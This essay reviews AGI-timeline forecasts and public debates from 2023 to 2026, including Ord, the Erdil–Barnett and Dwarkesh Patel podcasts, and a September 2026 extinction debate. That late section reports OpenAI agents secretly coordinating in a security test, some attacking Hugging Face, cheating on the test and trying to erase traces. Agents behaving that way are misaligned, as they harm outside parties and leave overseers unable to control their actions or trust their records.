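Ord's main reason is that informed, intelligent people still disagree after years of looking at the evidence. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. He also points out that the experts' own distributions are wide. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, and his median was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

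Ord overlays the three curves that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil drew in 2023. They have the same basic shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap a good deal despite their very different medians. He suggests that averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Using their answers at stage 0 of the scenario exercise, the average chance of AGI by 2027 was (50% + 20% + 6%) / 3, or about 25%. An average like this can be wider than any one forecaster's curve because it allows for any of them being right.

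An equal average is reasonable only if nothing distinguishes the three forecasters. Since 2023, AI progress has been closest to what Kokotajlo expected, faster than Cotra expected, and much faster than Erdil expected. This is a reason to give Kokotajlo more weight, but probably not much more, because these forecasts covered the next two years and the three disagree mostly about what comes after. Their disagreement has also narrowed. Erdil's median time to the milestone was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023 and about five times as long by March 2026, for roughly comparable milestones. A broad distribution should narrow as their disagreement does.

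In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested that experts don't average their views on how much AI will speed up economic growth because each side can explain why the other is wrong before hearing the details. Serious estimates range from 0.3 percentage points to more than 1,000% a year. People who expect little change note that electricity, television and computers never pushed growth in rich countries much above 2%, though enthusiasts expected a boom each time. Those who expect explosive growth point out that growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years, and think their opponents always assume some bottleneck without showing that it would hold. Cotra admitted that she leans towards the faster side and may not describe the slower one fairly.

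Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded that July, he still thought it was likely a decade away.

He also warns against quoting a single year, because people hear "2030" as a promise and stop listening when the year passes. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, which many news outlets reported as a prediction. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance that top-expert AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

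Ord thinks governments should prepare for AI to arrive early, because that is when they would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so he thinks writing one is still worthwhile.

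## Epoch AI's 2025 podcast debate on AGI timelines

Erdil's next long public argument about timelines was with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI. Epoch released their discussion on 28 March 2025 as Epoch After Hours' *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away* (2025), a podcast episode of just over four hours. In the episode's description, Erdil has the longest timelines of Epoch's researchers and Barnett the shortest. Barnett wasn't certain that his were the shortest, because two other colleagues gave similar dates. He also said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to transform the world much sooner than Barnett did. They estimated that Erdil's timeline was about three times as long as Barnett's, and Barnett's about three times as long as Amodei's.

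The debate had no moderator, and nobody recorded probabilities before and after it. Erdil and Barnett questioned each other freely, then spent most of the second half agreeing about what they thought others had gotten wrong.

Their disagreement is informative because they had so much in common. They used the same data on computing power and had done the same forecasting exercises at work. Both expected AI to transform the economy eventually and preferred to reason about it as economists do. Since they still differed by a factor of three, the cause was probably not a fact that one of them had missed. However, they also shared some opinions that many forecasters reject, and a debate between them could not test those.

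### Economic growth as the measure

Erdil suggested asking when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. His median was about 35 years, or roughly 2060, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years, or 2035 to 2040. They never settled whether they meant American or world growth. The threshold is easier to reach for the world, because poorer countries tend to grow faster.

American growth was then between 2% and 2.5% a year, and an ordinary technological boom would not raise it to 5%. Barnett thought computers and the internet had added one or two percentage points a year for a while, and Erdil thought they had added less. Erdil expected AI to make output in 2030 about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, which would add a little under one percentage point a year to growth. He considered this optimistic by economists' standards. Daron Acemoglu's widely cited estimate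 was a gain of 0.5% or 0.6% over ten years.

Growth could meet the threshold without AI. The American economy grew by more than 5% in each year from 1964 to 1966, and by almost 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. Requiring a couple of years in a row excludes a rebound like 2021's but not a boom like that of the 1960s.

Barnett had good reason to avoid the term AGI. He thought AI systems would become more general by degrees while remaining very good at some things and very bad at others, so no particular year would mark AGI's arrival. Growth statistics avoid this problem because they weight each ability by what people will pay for it.

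The drawback of this choice is that the answer combines two forecasts, one about what AI can do and one about what the economy does with it. Barnett showed this with a higher threshold of 30% growth a year. Even if AI matched people at everything and ran as cheaply as he hoped, he was only 70% to 80% sure that such growth would follow. At 75%, he would need to be 67% sure that the AI exists to give 30% growth even odds, because 0.67 × 0.75 is about 0.5. His median for 30% growth was therefore 20 years or slightly more, compared with 10 to 15 years or less for the necessary AI.

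Economic growth also doesn't measure much of what people worry about or hope for. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to output. Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky that the world may look ordinary until close to the end could expect AGI by 2030 and no growth boom. The distinction mattered less for Erdil, whose median for an AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, only five years earlier than his median for 5% growth.

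### Whether benchmark scores carry over to jobs

Barnett was impressed by how quickly AI systems mastered every test people set them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, they went from slightly better than guessing to beating graduate students within about a year. He thought this showed real progress in general reasoning.

Erdil thought the tests measured the wrong abilities. His argument extends Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy. Evolution most strongly optimized the abilities every human needs, so people are all about equally good at them and machines will find them hard to match. It never selected for chess. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing to get from a club player's level to a world champion's, counting better software as extra computing. Human brains vary far less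 than that in size or energy use, so the gap between players suggests that brains aren't optimized for chess. Exams and job interviews test abilities like chess, in which people vary widely, because an employer learns nothing from testing an ability that every applicant has. Barnett agreed and suggested assembling IKEA furniture as a better test for AI.

Erdil also described two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who writes about the failures of language models. In one, a model pays a dollar each time it opens one of several numbered files, only one of which contains a password. The model is told that if a file is empty, all the lower-numbered files are empty too, so the password must be in the last file. Reasoning models opened files at random instead. In the other puzzle, the password could be in any of ten files and is worth three dollars. A search costs about five dollars on average, so the best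 move is not to play, but the models played and lost money.

Barnett expected models to solve puzzles of this kind within a few years. Erdil expected it to take longer, and said that when models solve one set of simple puzzles, people find others that are no harder for a human. But critics search for failures, as Barnett noted, and they will find some until almost none are left, so a new failure is weak evidence of how many remain. Choosing a varied set of tasks in advance and tracking how many of them models can do would be more informative.

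### Agency and long tasks

The two men agreed that AI was bad at carrying out plans. Claude, Anthropic's model, had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the game *Pokémon Red*, although it had been trained on many guides to the game. Barnett had tried Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, and watched it get stuck in loops, although a chatbot could have given instructions for escaping them.

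Barnett thought the main obstacle was coherence over time. Models forgot the outline of a conversation after a few hours, while most jobs depend on months of accumulated context. He thought this might be solved in the next few years, but was wary because people had been predicting that for a while. Erdil accepted that a solution could bring in trillions of dollars a year, but not that it could produce explosive growth. He considered common sense a separate problem, since Fraser's puzzles are short and models fail them anyway.

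Erdil and Barnett had similar views on how agents might improve. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (fragments of text) recording models making and carrying out plans would be enough to turn existing models into competent agents. But nobody had such records or a clear way to produce them. Barnett suggested recording people at work, which might teach a model enough to succeed sometimes. Developers could then train it on its own successful attempts, as they had done for reasoning. Erdil said this was probably the most promising route he could see.

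The remaining question was how much a model's general knowledge would help it with this new kind of task. This had also been the main crux of the dialogue Habryka moderated in 2023. Erdil pointed out that OpenAI's o3-mini had solved a hard problem by the mathematician Daniel Litt mostly because it knew obscure results, and that it was not especially good at proving the individual steps. He also said he had never seen a language model come up with an interesting new mathematical definition. Barnett agreed with every point but still expected developers to fix the weaknesses. He said that before language models existed, he wouldn't have expected even as much transfer as they already showed.

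### How many abilities are left

Barnett also extrapolated from the pace at which AI had gained new abilities. AI mastered games such as Go in the late 2010s, ordinary language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four abilities remain, perhaps including agency and robotics, AI would be able to do everything in 10 to 15 years at the same pace.

Erdil replied that the computing power behind the best models had grown by about nine factors of ten while those three abilities arrived, and that a little over three more were likely by 2030. At three factors of ten per ability, that would be enough for one more. After 2030 the growth would slow, because companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly. Barnett called this "a very good point".

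By this reasoning, the timeline depends heavily on how many abilities are missing. If computing power grew tenfold every five years after 2030, for example, each ability after the next one would take 15 years. With two missing, the last would arrive around 2045, and with three, around 2060, which is Erdil's median for growth. Barnett's dates require either fewer missing abilities or ones that need less computing power. He suggested that agency alone might create a lot of value, and that the economic effect could come suddenly once the last missing ability arrived, since each ability is worth much more in combination with the others.

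Erdil doubted that agency would come next. He thought long context or a real command of images and video might come next instead. He said that people could have claimed in 2010 that only one or two problems were left, and that each advance since then had exposed missing abilities nobody had thought to list. His point about the past is fair, but it doesn't show how many problems remain now.

Erdil's other reason for a long tail was that a lack of computing power could no longer explain AI's missing abilities. Before about 2022, people could say that models were less capable than humans because they used less computation than a brain. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed the 10^24 operations that a person's brain might perform while growing up, and AI still lacked basic abilities. He concluded that developers' methods were much less efficient than the brain's, and he didn't know how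 quickly they were catching up.

He gave about a 15% chance of AI matching the human brain by 2030. At that annual rate, the chance would reach 50% in about 21 years. His median timelines were longer because he expected progress to slow as growth in computing power slowed. Barnett agreed that a breakthrough was most likely in the next decade, and gave it a higher probability.

### What revenue shows

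As in his reply under the 2023 transcript, Erdil said that revenue had changed his mind most. He had expected its growth to slow as AI companies became larger, but it barely had. OpenAI expected to earn about $12 billion in 2025, triple the previous year's total, and forecast $100 billion for 2029, which he no longer found implausible. The figure Axios reports in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which comes from unnamed sources, would put the company well ahead of its forecast.

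Four weeks after the episode, Erdil (2025) used revenue to forecast AI timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. People in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year from jobs that can be done from home. The country produces a quarter of the world's output, so Erdil multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion and reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then estimated when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would earn that much in a year. Its revenue was running at nearly $160 billion a year, about seven doublings short, so at roughly one doubling a year this would take seven or eight years.

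Erdil expected the growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought the growth rate would most plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 1/0.7, or 1.4, years, the seventh takes more than eight, and all seven together take about 26. Erdil's median was about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take no more than ten.

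His article also argues that more revenue will require more chips. AI earned about $10,000 a year for every top-end chip in use, roughly the world's average output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become much more capable. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024. Eight billion human brains perform perhaps 2,000 times as many. He thought chips might overtake brains in about 20 years if the world spent $10 trillion a year on chips.

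Nvidia's sales were growing at 78% a year in early 2025. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) puts growth at 106% in the year to July 2026, and the annual rate of sales at about $385 billion. Erdil had noted that sales since ChatGPT had followed a straight line, which would have reached only about $280 billion by then. He thought extrapolating that line was too pessimistic, and eighteen months is too short to rule out his preferred curve, but so far growth has sped up when he expected it to slow.

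### Opinions they shared

Erdil and Barnett expected AI to transform the world mostly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, rather than through research. Amodei, by contrast, had described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Erdil thought extra brilliant researchers would soon run short of experiments and data. He compared this to the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence was worth 40,000 soldiers, since ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000.

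Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay the two wrote together, supports this case with figures. It attributes only about a fifth of US labor productivity growth since 1988 to research and development. It also finds that AI could do only six of fourteen medical scientists' tasks by abstract reasoning alone, including one of the five most important. If researchers need so many other skills, AI will probably automate many routine jobs before it can replace researchers.

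Most of the shortest timelines, including Kokotajlo's, rely on the argument that AI will soon speed up its own development. Nobody in the conversation defended this argument. Erdil admits in his article that his reasons for rejecting it are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI software progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in the chip supply. A debate with Kokotajlo would probably have centered on that estimate.

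### What would change their minds

Erdil said he would be persuaded by a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency that he trusted. Another sign would be models suddenly becoming good at Pokémon, especially at games they had never seen a guide for. He said this would persuade him more than revenue had.

METR had published its time-horizon trend earlier that month, though neither man mentioned it. Progress on that measure has been rapid since, but it is unclear whether the trend captures what Erdil meant by agency, because there are doubts about how well the measure carries over to ordinary work.

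The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) provides a clearer check by putting AI agents into small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is close to the sudden competence Erdil had asked for. The games are much smaller than Pokémon, so they test learning new rules more than following a plan for days.

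Barnett named no signal that would change his mind. He said the failures he had seen in Operator and models' persistent trouble with coherence were among his reasons for not expecting a transformation within five years. Several more years of these problems would presumably have lengthened his timeline, but METR's results suggest that models have improved a good deal at long tasks.

### Why neither moved

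Neither man changed his median during the conversation. Barnett thought they had "some same underlying model" with different parameters. Erdil suspected that they disagreed about how many big discoveries were left, and that some of the disagreement dated from before they learned about AI. Before looking into the subject, Erdil would have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett remembered expecting something similar late in the 21st century.

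Barnett's earlier estimate of late in the century was then perhaps 70 years off, about a third of Erdil's 200. In 2025, Barnett's median for 5% growth was still about a third of Erdil's. The earlier figures are rough recollections, but the similar ratios fit Barnett's suggestion that the two had started in different places and responded to the evidence in much the same way. If so, reviewing the same evidence together was unlikely to close the gap. They would have had to argue about their starting points, such as how often a technology that seems close turns out to need several more inventions.

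Erdil's median timeline for automating remote work had shortened from 40 years to 30 since 2023. In his best challenge, Barnett asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way" if new evidence always shortened his timelines. A forecaster who can predict which way his estimate will move should move it now, by the same averaging rule that applies to cruxes. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

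In his April article, he estimated that full automation of remote work was only 20 years away, and Ord was still citing the resulting date of 2045 a year later. The article doesn't mention the 30 years he had given on the podcast, so the change could reflect new thinking, the new method based on revenue, or how loosely he held the earlier number. Two changes in a row towards earlier dates would happen by chance one time in four, so they only mildly support Barnett's suspicion. But a shift of ten years in one month is nearly half the distance between the two men's medians for growth, so some of their disagreement may have rested on estimates that could change just as easily.

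## Opposed interviews and debates on other podcasts, 2024 to 2026

In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two pairs of guests with opposing views in separate episodes of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended their scenario *AI 2027* on the day they published it. Later that month, a few weeks after debating Barnett in March, Erdil made his case again alongside Tamay Besiroglu. The two had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, though he argued against its founders for much of the conversation.

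Patel interviewed the two pairs separately, but he put some of the first pair's arguments to the second and raised his own objections with both. Other hosts have brought opponents together in person. Most of those debates were about the risk of catastrophe, while Patel's guests gave dates for AI milestones.

### How the same progress gives 2027 and 2045

Erdil thought an AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. Besiroglu told Patel to shorten that timeline by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041. Alexander and Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence possibly in 2028.

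Patel asked why full automation should take so long when AI had gone from the first ChatGPT to reasoning models in about two years. Erdil replied that no trend line ends at full automation. He said AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and extrapolating that share would put full automation centuries away, which he didn't believe either. He and Besiroglu preferred to count the big abilities still missing, as Erdil had done with Barnett.

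Patel suggested that current models were nearly AGI already and that developers were holding them back by giving them too little context and the wrong training. He said reasoning had seemed hard, yet a small amount of extra training had unlocked it. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would first have needed an internet's worth of text, far more chips and much cheaper ways to run a model. He expected agency would also look simple once somebody had it working, after years of preparatory work.

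Alexander told Patel to think of the forecast as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress happening during 2027 and 2028. Taken literally, this remark implies that he expected ordinary progress to take longer than Erdil did. So the two pairs disagreed mainly about how much AI would speed up its own development.

### Whether experiments would hold back automated researchers

Kokotajlo and Alexander measure this speed-up with a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress a developer makes in one month with AI's help. Kokotajlo guessed that algorithms would improve about 5 times as fast once AI could do all the coding and 25 times as fast once it could do all the research. With superintelligent researchers, the multiplier might be in the hundreds or about 1,000.

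The figures for coding and research apply only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo said that a fivefold multiplier would make overall AI progress about 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of chips would grow at its usual speed. That implies algorithms account for three-eighths of progress, since 3/8 × 5 + 5/8 × 1 = 2.5. If they account for half, as he had suggested elsewhere, overall progress would be three times as fast.

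Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was limiting AI progress. Friends at the AI companies had told him that only 20 or 30 people worked on the core of training a new model. If more people would help, he asked, why didn't Google move all its best engineers onto that team? He also used the Napoleon comparison that Erdil had used with Barnett.

Kokotajlo accepted most of this. His estimates already assumed that extra copies of an AI researcher would soon add very little. He listed four inputs to research: the number of researchers, how fast they think, their taste in choosing experiments, and the compute to run them. By mid-2027 in his scenario, AI has supplied so much of the first two that only taste and compute still matter.

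Erdil and Besiroglu thought compute would matter much sooner. Besiroglu pointed out that software had improved at about the same rate as hardware for decades, and that progress in AI algorithms sped up just when developers began using far more compute. Big advances also tend to come from companies with many chips, and several of them, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), were largely ways of using chips better.

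Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil said this didn't contradict his view, because if research needs both ideas and compute, a badly run company can waste its chips. He asked how far better ideas could go while the supply of chips stayed almost fixed.

Patel then brought up a survey that Kokotajlo had described to him. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third of the usual amount. He chose a thirtieth because he supposed that AI systems doing research would work 30 times as fast as people with the same chips. If each month of the systems' working time produced a third of a normal month's progress, they would make ten months of progress in one calendar month (30 × 1/3).

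Two simple formulas show how much depends on the answer. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and K the compute for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. The survey fits

progress = L^0.68 × K^0.32

With a thirtieth of the compute, progress falls to about a third. With 30 times as much thinking and the same compute, it rises about tenfold, and with 1,000 times as much thinking it rises about 110-fold. Now suppose that thinking and compute can hardly replace each other:

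progress = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Kokotajlo's multipliers are reasonable under the first formula. Under the second, thirty times as much thinking speeds progress up only 1.9 times, and no amount can more than double it, so an explosion driven by software alone is impossible.

The survey seems to rule out the second formula, which implies that a researcher with a thirtieth of the compute would make only a fifteenth of the usual progress. Erdil objected that the researchers had imagined losing their own chips while their colleagues kept theirs. They could then still use discoveries those colleagues had made on large computers. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute.

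Erdil's objection is a good one, but he has no measurement either. Besiroglu said that estimates of how software responds to research effort left it unclear whether progress would accelerate, even if experiments were no constraint. He knew that some AI companies gave teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wanted to see the results, though he thought even those would be too mild a test. He said that if AGI did arrive in 2027, a software-driven explosion would be quite likely, because compute could not have grown much by then.

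### Why older abilities may be harder to automate

Erdil had argued with Barnett that abilities at which all people are about equally good are hard for machines to match. On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu added that people have had advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years, and chess and mathematics for much less. Evolution had little time to improve the brain at these skills, and they did little for survival, so he argued that human performance is a low standard that machines can pass quickly. Seeing, moving and acting in a cluttered world are far older skills, and evolution has made brains very efficient at them.

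Patel turned the argument around, saying that a lion can't do remote work either and that the ability to make and carry out long plans sets people apart from other animals. If that ability is also recent, he said, AI should acquire it soon.

Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that the genome holds too little information to specify those goals in detail. He thought people differ from other animals mostly because language and culture let them learn from much better material. In his view, a person who had never been taught anything would do only slightly better than a lion in an unfamiliar desert. He therefore thought an AI that combined animals' abilities with what models already know might already be AGI.

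If Erdil is right, language removed a handicap that AI systems have never had, so the human lead over chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky cited in 2021, may not mean AI will make a similar jump. Patel drew this conclusion but then doubted it, because AI systems will be able to copy and merge everything they know, which might be as large a change as language was.

The dispute about planning matters most for AGI timelines. METR's time horizons have kept growing quickly since April 2025, which fits Patel's reading better than Erdil's. But Erdil had already argued on the podcast that METR had to use compact tasks with clear scores, whereas real research means working in a huge code base from vague instructions. A person who could do METR's tasks would probably be a good researcher, he said, but an AI can do them while lacking many abilities that every person has.

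### Where the two episodes answer each other

Patel asked both pairs for a historical case in which one input grew enormously, the others didn't, and output still rose sharply. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machines and buildings multiplied much faster than people. Erdil thought it depended on the inputs, because a factory without aluminium can build a heavier aeroplane from another metal, but an army of 100 soldiers can achieve little, however brilliant its general. Neither example settles much. Capital could grow without limit in Kokotajlo's case, whereas *AI 2027* describes growth in thinking while physical equipment lags behind.

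He also asked both pairs why models that had read nearly everything had not made discoveries by connecting facts from different fields. Alexander said people rarely do this either, and that few English speakers notice that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until somebody tells them. Kokotajlo thought models had failed mainly because nobody had trained them to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu took the failure more seriously, since reasoning models had existed for half a year without producing one even slightly interesting mathematical concept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites new contributions that AI systems have since made to theoretical physics. These somewhat support Kokotajlo's explanation, though a new result is not the same as a new concept.

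The pairs were closer on factories than on software. Alexander expected superintelligent AI to produce a million robots a month within a year of setting out to do so. He reasoned that AI companies could buy car factories, which took about three years to convert to making a bomber an hour in the Second World War, and that superintelligence might do it three times as fast. Erdil told Patel that he found a city of robot factories in the desert much more plausible than an explosion in software alone, because the hardware would be growing as well. But he doubted that the city would be efficient, since the chip industry depends on suppliers all over the world.

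Patel was more sceptical of the factories than Erdil. Kokotajlo asked him how long superintelligent AI would need, starting in early 2028, to build an economy that could run without people. Patel guessed 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it would take about a year. They also disagreed about how long a million AI researchers would take to learn to work as an organization. Kokotajlo's scenario allows six to eight months, and Patel said five years. Kokotajlo replied that five years would be about 250 years for minds running 50 times as fast as ours, although he could imagine 18 months. Patel's estimates were roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in both cases, which suggests one general doubt about speed more than two separate objections.

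The pairs talk past each other mainly about what counts as the arrival of AGI. Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 and thought this would mean little, because nobody's whole job is booking flights. Alexander said he and Kokotajlo were less interested in when AI would acquire the last few human skills than in when its coding would speed up research. So evidence about travel bookings or call centres is relevant to Erdil's milestone but hardly to Alexander's. Research is the one job that matters to both pairs, and Kokotajlo conceded that the automated coders of early 2027 in his scenario would still lack research taste and perhaps organizational skill.

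Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a newly released video game it knew nothing about and play it to the end, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion. Revenue of $100 billion would not change his mind much, since he already gave that about a 40% chance. OpenAI's reported revenue rate of nearly $70 billion in September 2026 is therefore still within what he expected.

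Patel, the host, probably shifted his view the most. He said he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion three or four times while preparing for the *AI 2027* interview. Separate episodes have the advantage that the interviewer must understand both sides to argue against them. But when Patel put one pair's argument to the other, the first pair was not there to correct his version.

### Karpathy's ten years

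In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, told Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He was also dismissive of AI agents at the time, but new tools, rather than an opponent's argument, soon changed his mind. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karpathy called agents "slop" that month and completely reversed his view two months later, describing them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

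The reversal was about what agents can do for programmers. Someone can find agents transformative and still expect AGI to take another ten years. Wiblin had recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but opinion had shifted back by the time he published it. He thought the newer evidence of acceleration was less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

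An AGI date given in an interview can therefore become outdated within weeks, whereas the regular forecasts from Kokotajlo's group show when a number changed and why.

### Opponents in one room

Kokotajlo has taken part in both kinds of exchange. In November 2024, the hosts of a new podcast at the science magazine Undark brought him together with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about imminent AI catastrophe. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) presents their conversation about risk as an attempt to find common ground without forcing agreement.

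Seven months later Kokotajlo debated AGI timelines with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has since also bet money on his skeptical view. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a two-hour debate published on 24 June, he predicted AGI by 2028 from trends in computing power. Marcus replied that AI still had not solved basic problems of cognition that he had described in 2001. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was the third guest.

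Marcus's argument is stronger the longer people have seriously tried to solve those problems. The problems had been open for 24 years, but developers had trained very large models for only about five of those years, so most of that period provides little evidence of what such training can do. Kokotajlo's trend in computing power, however, doesn't show how much is enough for AGI, which had also been his weak point against Erdil in 2023.

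In January 2026, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) brought together two researchers who had written opposing essays, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, to debate hardware. Dettmers argued that physical limits will prevent AGI, because chips spend much of their time and energy moving data between memory and processor, and the time and energy this takes will not keep falling. Fu argued that developers were still wasting much of the performance of their existing chips.

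These claims can both be true. Suppose that developers use only a tenth of what their chips could do. Using all of it would equal about 3.3 doublings of compute (log₂ 10), and after that Dettmers's limits would apply. In Cotra's framework, 3.3 doublings is a large share of the gap for somebody who thinks AGI is a few doublings away, but only about a sixth of it for somebody who thinks AGI needs twenty. Unused performance can therefore support a short timeline only for people who already believe the gap is small.

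Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who agree that AGI is coming, appeared on stage together at Davos that month. According to *Davos 2026 Recap* (2026), they disagreed about how fast it would arrive and what would drive it.

### The September 2026 debate on extinction

Steven Bartlett, the British entrepreneur who hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, released the best-documented recent debate on 17 September 2026. It ran for more than two hours and drew 1.6 million YouTube views in less than a day. The question was whether AI could drive humanity extinct, and the moderator asked for estimates of that risk at the start and again near the end. Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir y otro que* (2026) reports each guest's answer.

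Bartlett had asked every guest to bring a probability in an envelope.

| Guest | Written estimate | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | "A guarantee", if anyone builds general superintelligence | No new figure |
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | "Much more" than 10% | No new figure |
| Ed Zitron, technology critic | Zero | 1% |
| Andrew McAfee, MIT researcher | About zero, a "rounding error" | Unchanged |

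Yampolskiy's and Zitron's answers are compatible, though they sound like opposite extremes. Yampolskiy gave the chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, while Zitron said zero because he didn't think language models lead to superintelligence at all. Much of the difference between them was about whether and when the technology will exist, a question about timelines that the envelopes didn't cover.

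Zitron's move from zero to 1% is also smaller than it looks, because he changed the event he was estimating. He explained that he was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not of machines with wills of their own. His original zero can't have been a considered probability, because no evidence could raise an estimate of exactly zero.

All four guests agreed that in July some 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly coordinated during a security test, and that about 700 of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soares described how the agents had cheated on their test and tried to remove the traces. Zitron accepted this account but blamed the companies, and compared the situation to a chimpanzee with a gun. He agreed with Soares and Yampolskiy that the companies were reckless, and he wanted to cut off their computing power, which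 Yampolskiy also supported.

McAfee conceded more than Zitron but changed his view less. He said that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that people, including him, had underestimated AI progress for years, but that his estimate had not moved during the meeting. His reason was partly the harm that delay would cause. By his figures, self-driving cars might prevent at least 90% of roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. He would call for regulation if an AI seized San Francisco's driverless taxis, ran people over, and nobody could switch it off for a week or a month.

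This threshold is more useful than his probability because it shows what would change his mind. But it is a poor test for anyone who fears a sudden loss of control, because the damage would have begun by the time it was reached. McAfee's admission that he underestimated progress ought to shorten his timelines for AI capabilities, but it need not raise his estimate of extinction risk if he thinks capable systems will stay controllable. FRI's sceptics had reasoned the same way in 2023.

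By November, some debates billed as about AGI had turned to policy. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### What such conversations disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied these disputes on a larger scale in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to analyse transcripts up to March 2026 from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running series of interviews with scientists and technology executives. Like Patel's pairs, the guests mostly appeared alone, so the study compares people who may never have met. It covers existential risk, jobs and human relationships, but does not measure timelines themselves.

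The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from another speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. In 82% of these pairs, the conclusions actually conflicted. For each conflict, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if all the others disappeared.

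| Type of premise | Share of all premises (existential risk) | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected from the number of forecasts in their arguments, and about current facts half as often as expected. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is optimistic about the risk. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree mainly about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, a question Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021.

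This agrees with FRI's finding that the two sides could accept the same near-term facts and still disagree about the century. It also matches Bartlett's debate, where agreement about the Hugging Face attack barely changed the estimates. Forecasts can eventually be checked against evidence, so a dispute that rests on them should be easier to settle than one about values, if the forecasts resolve soon enough to matter.

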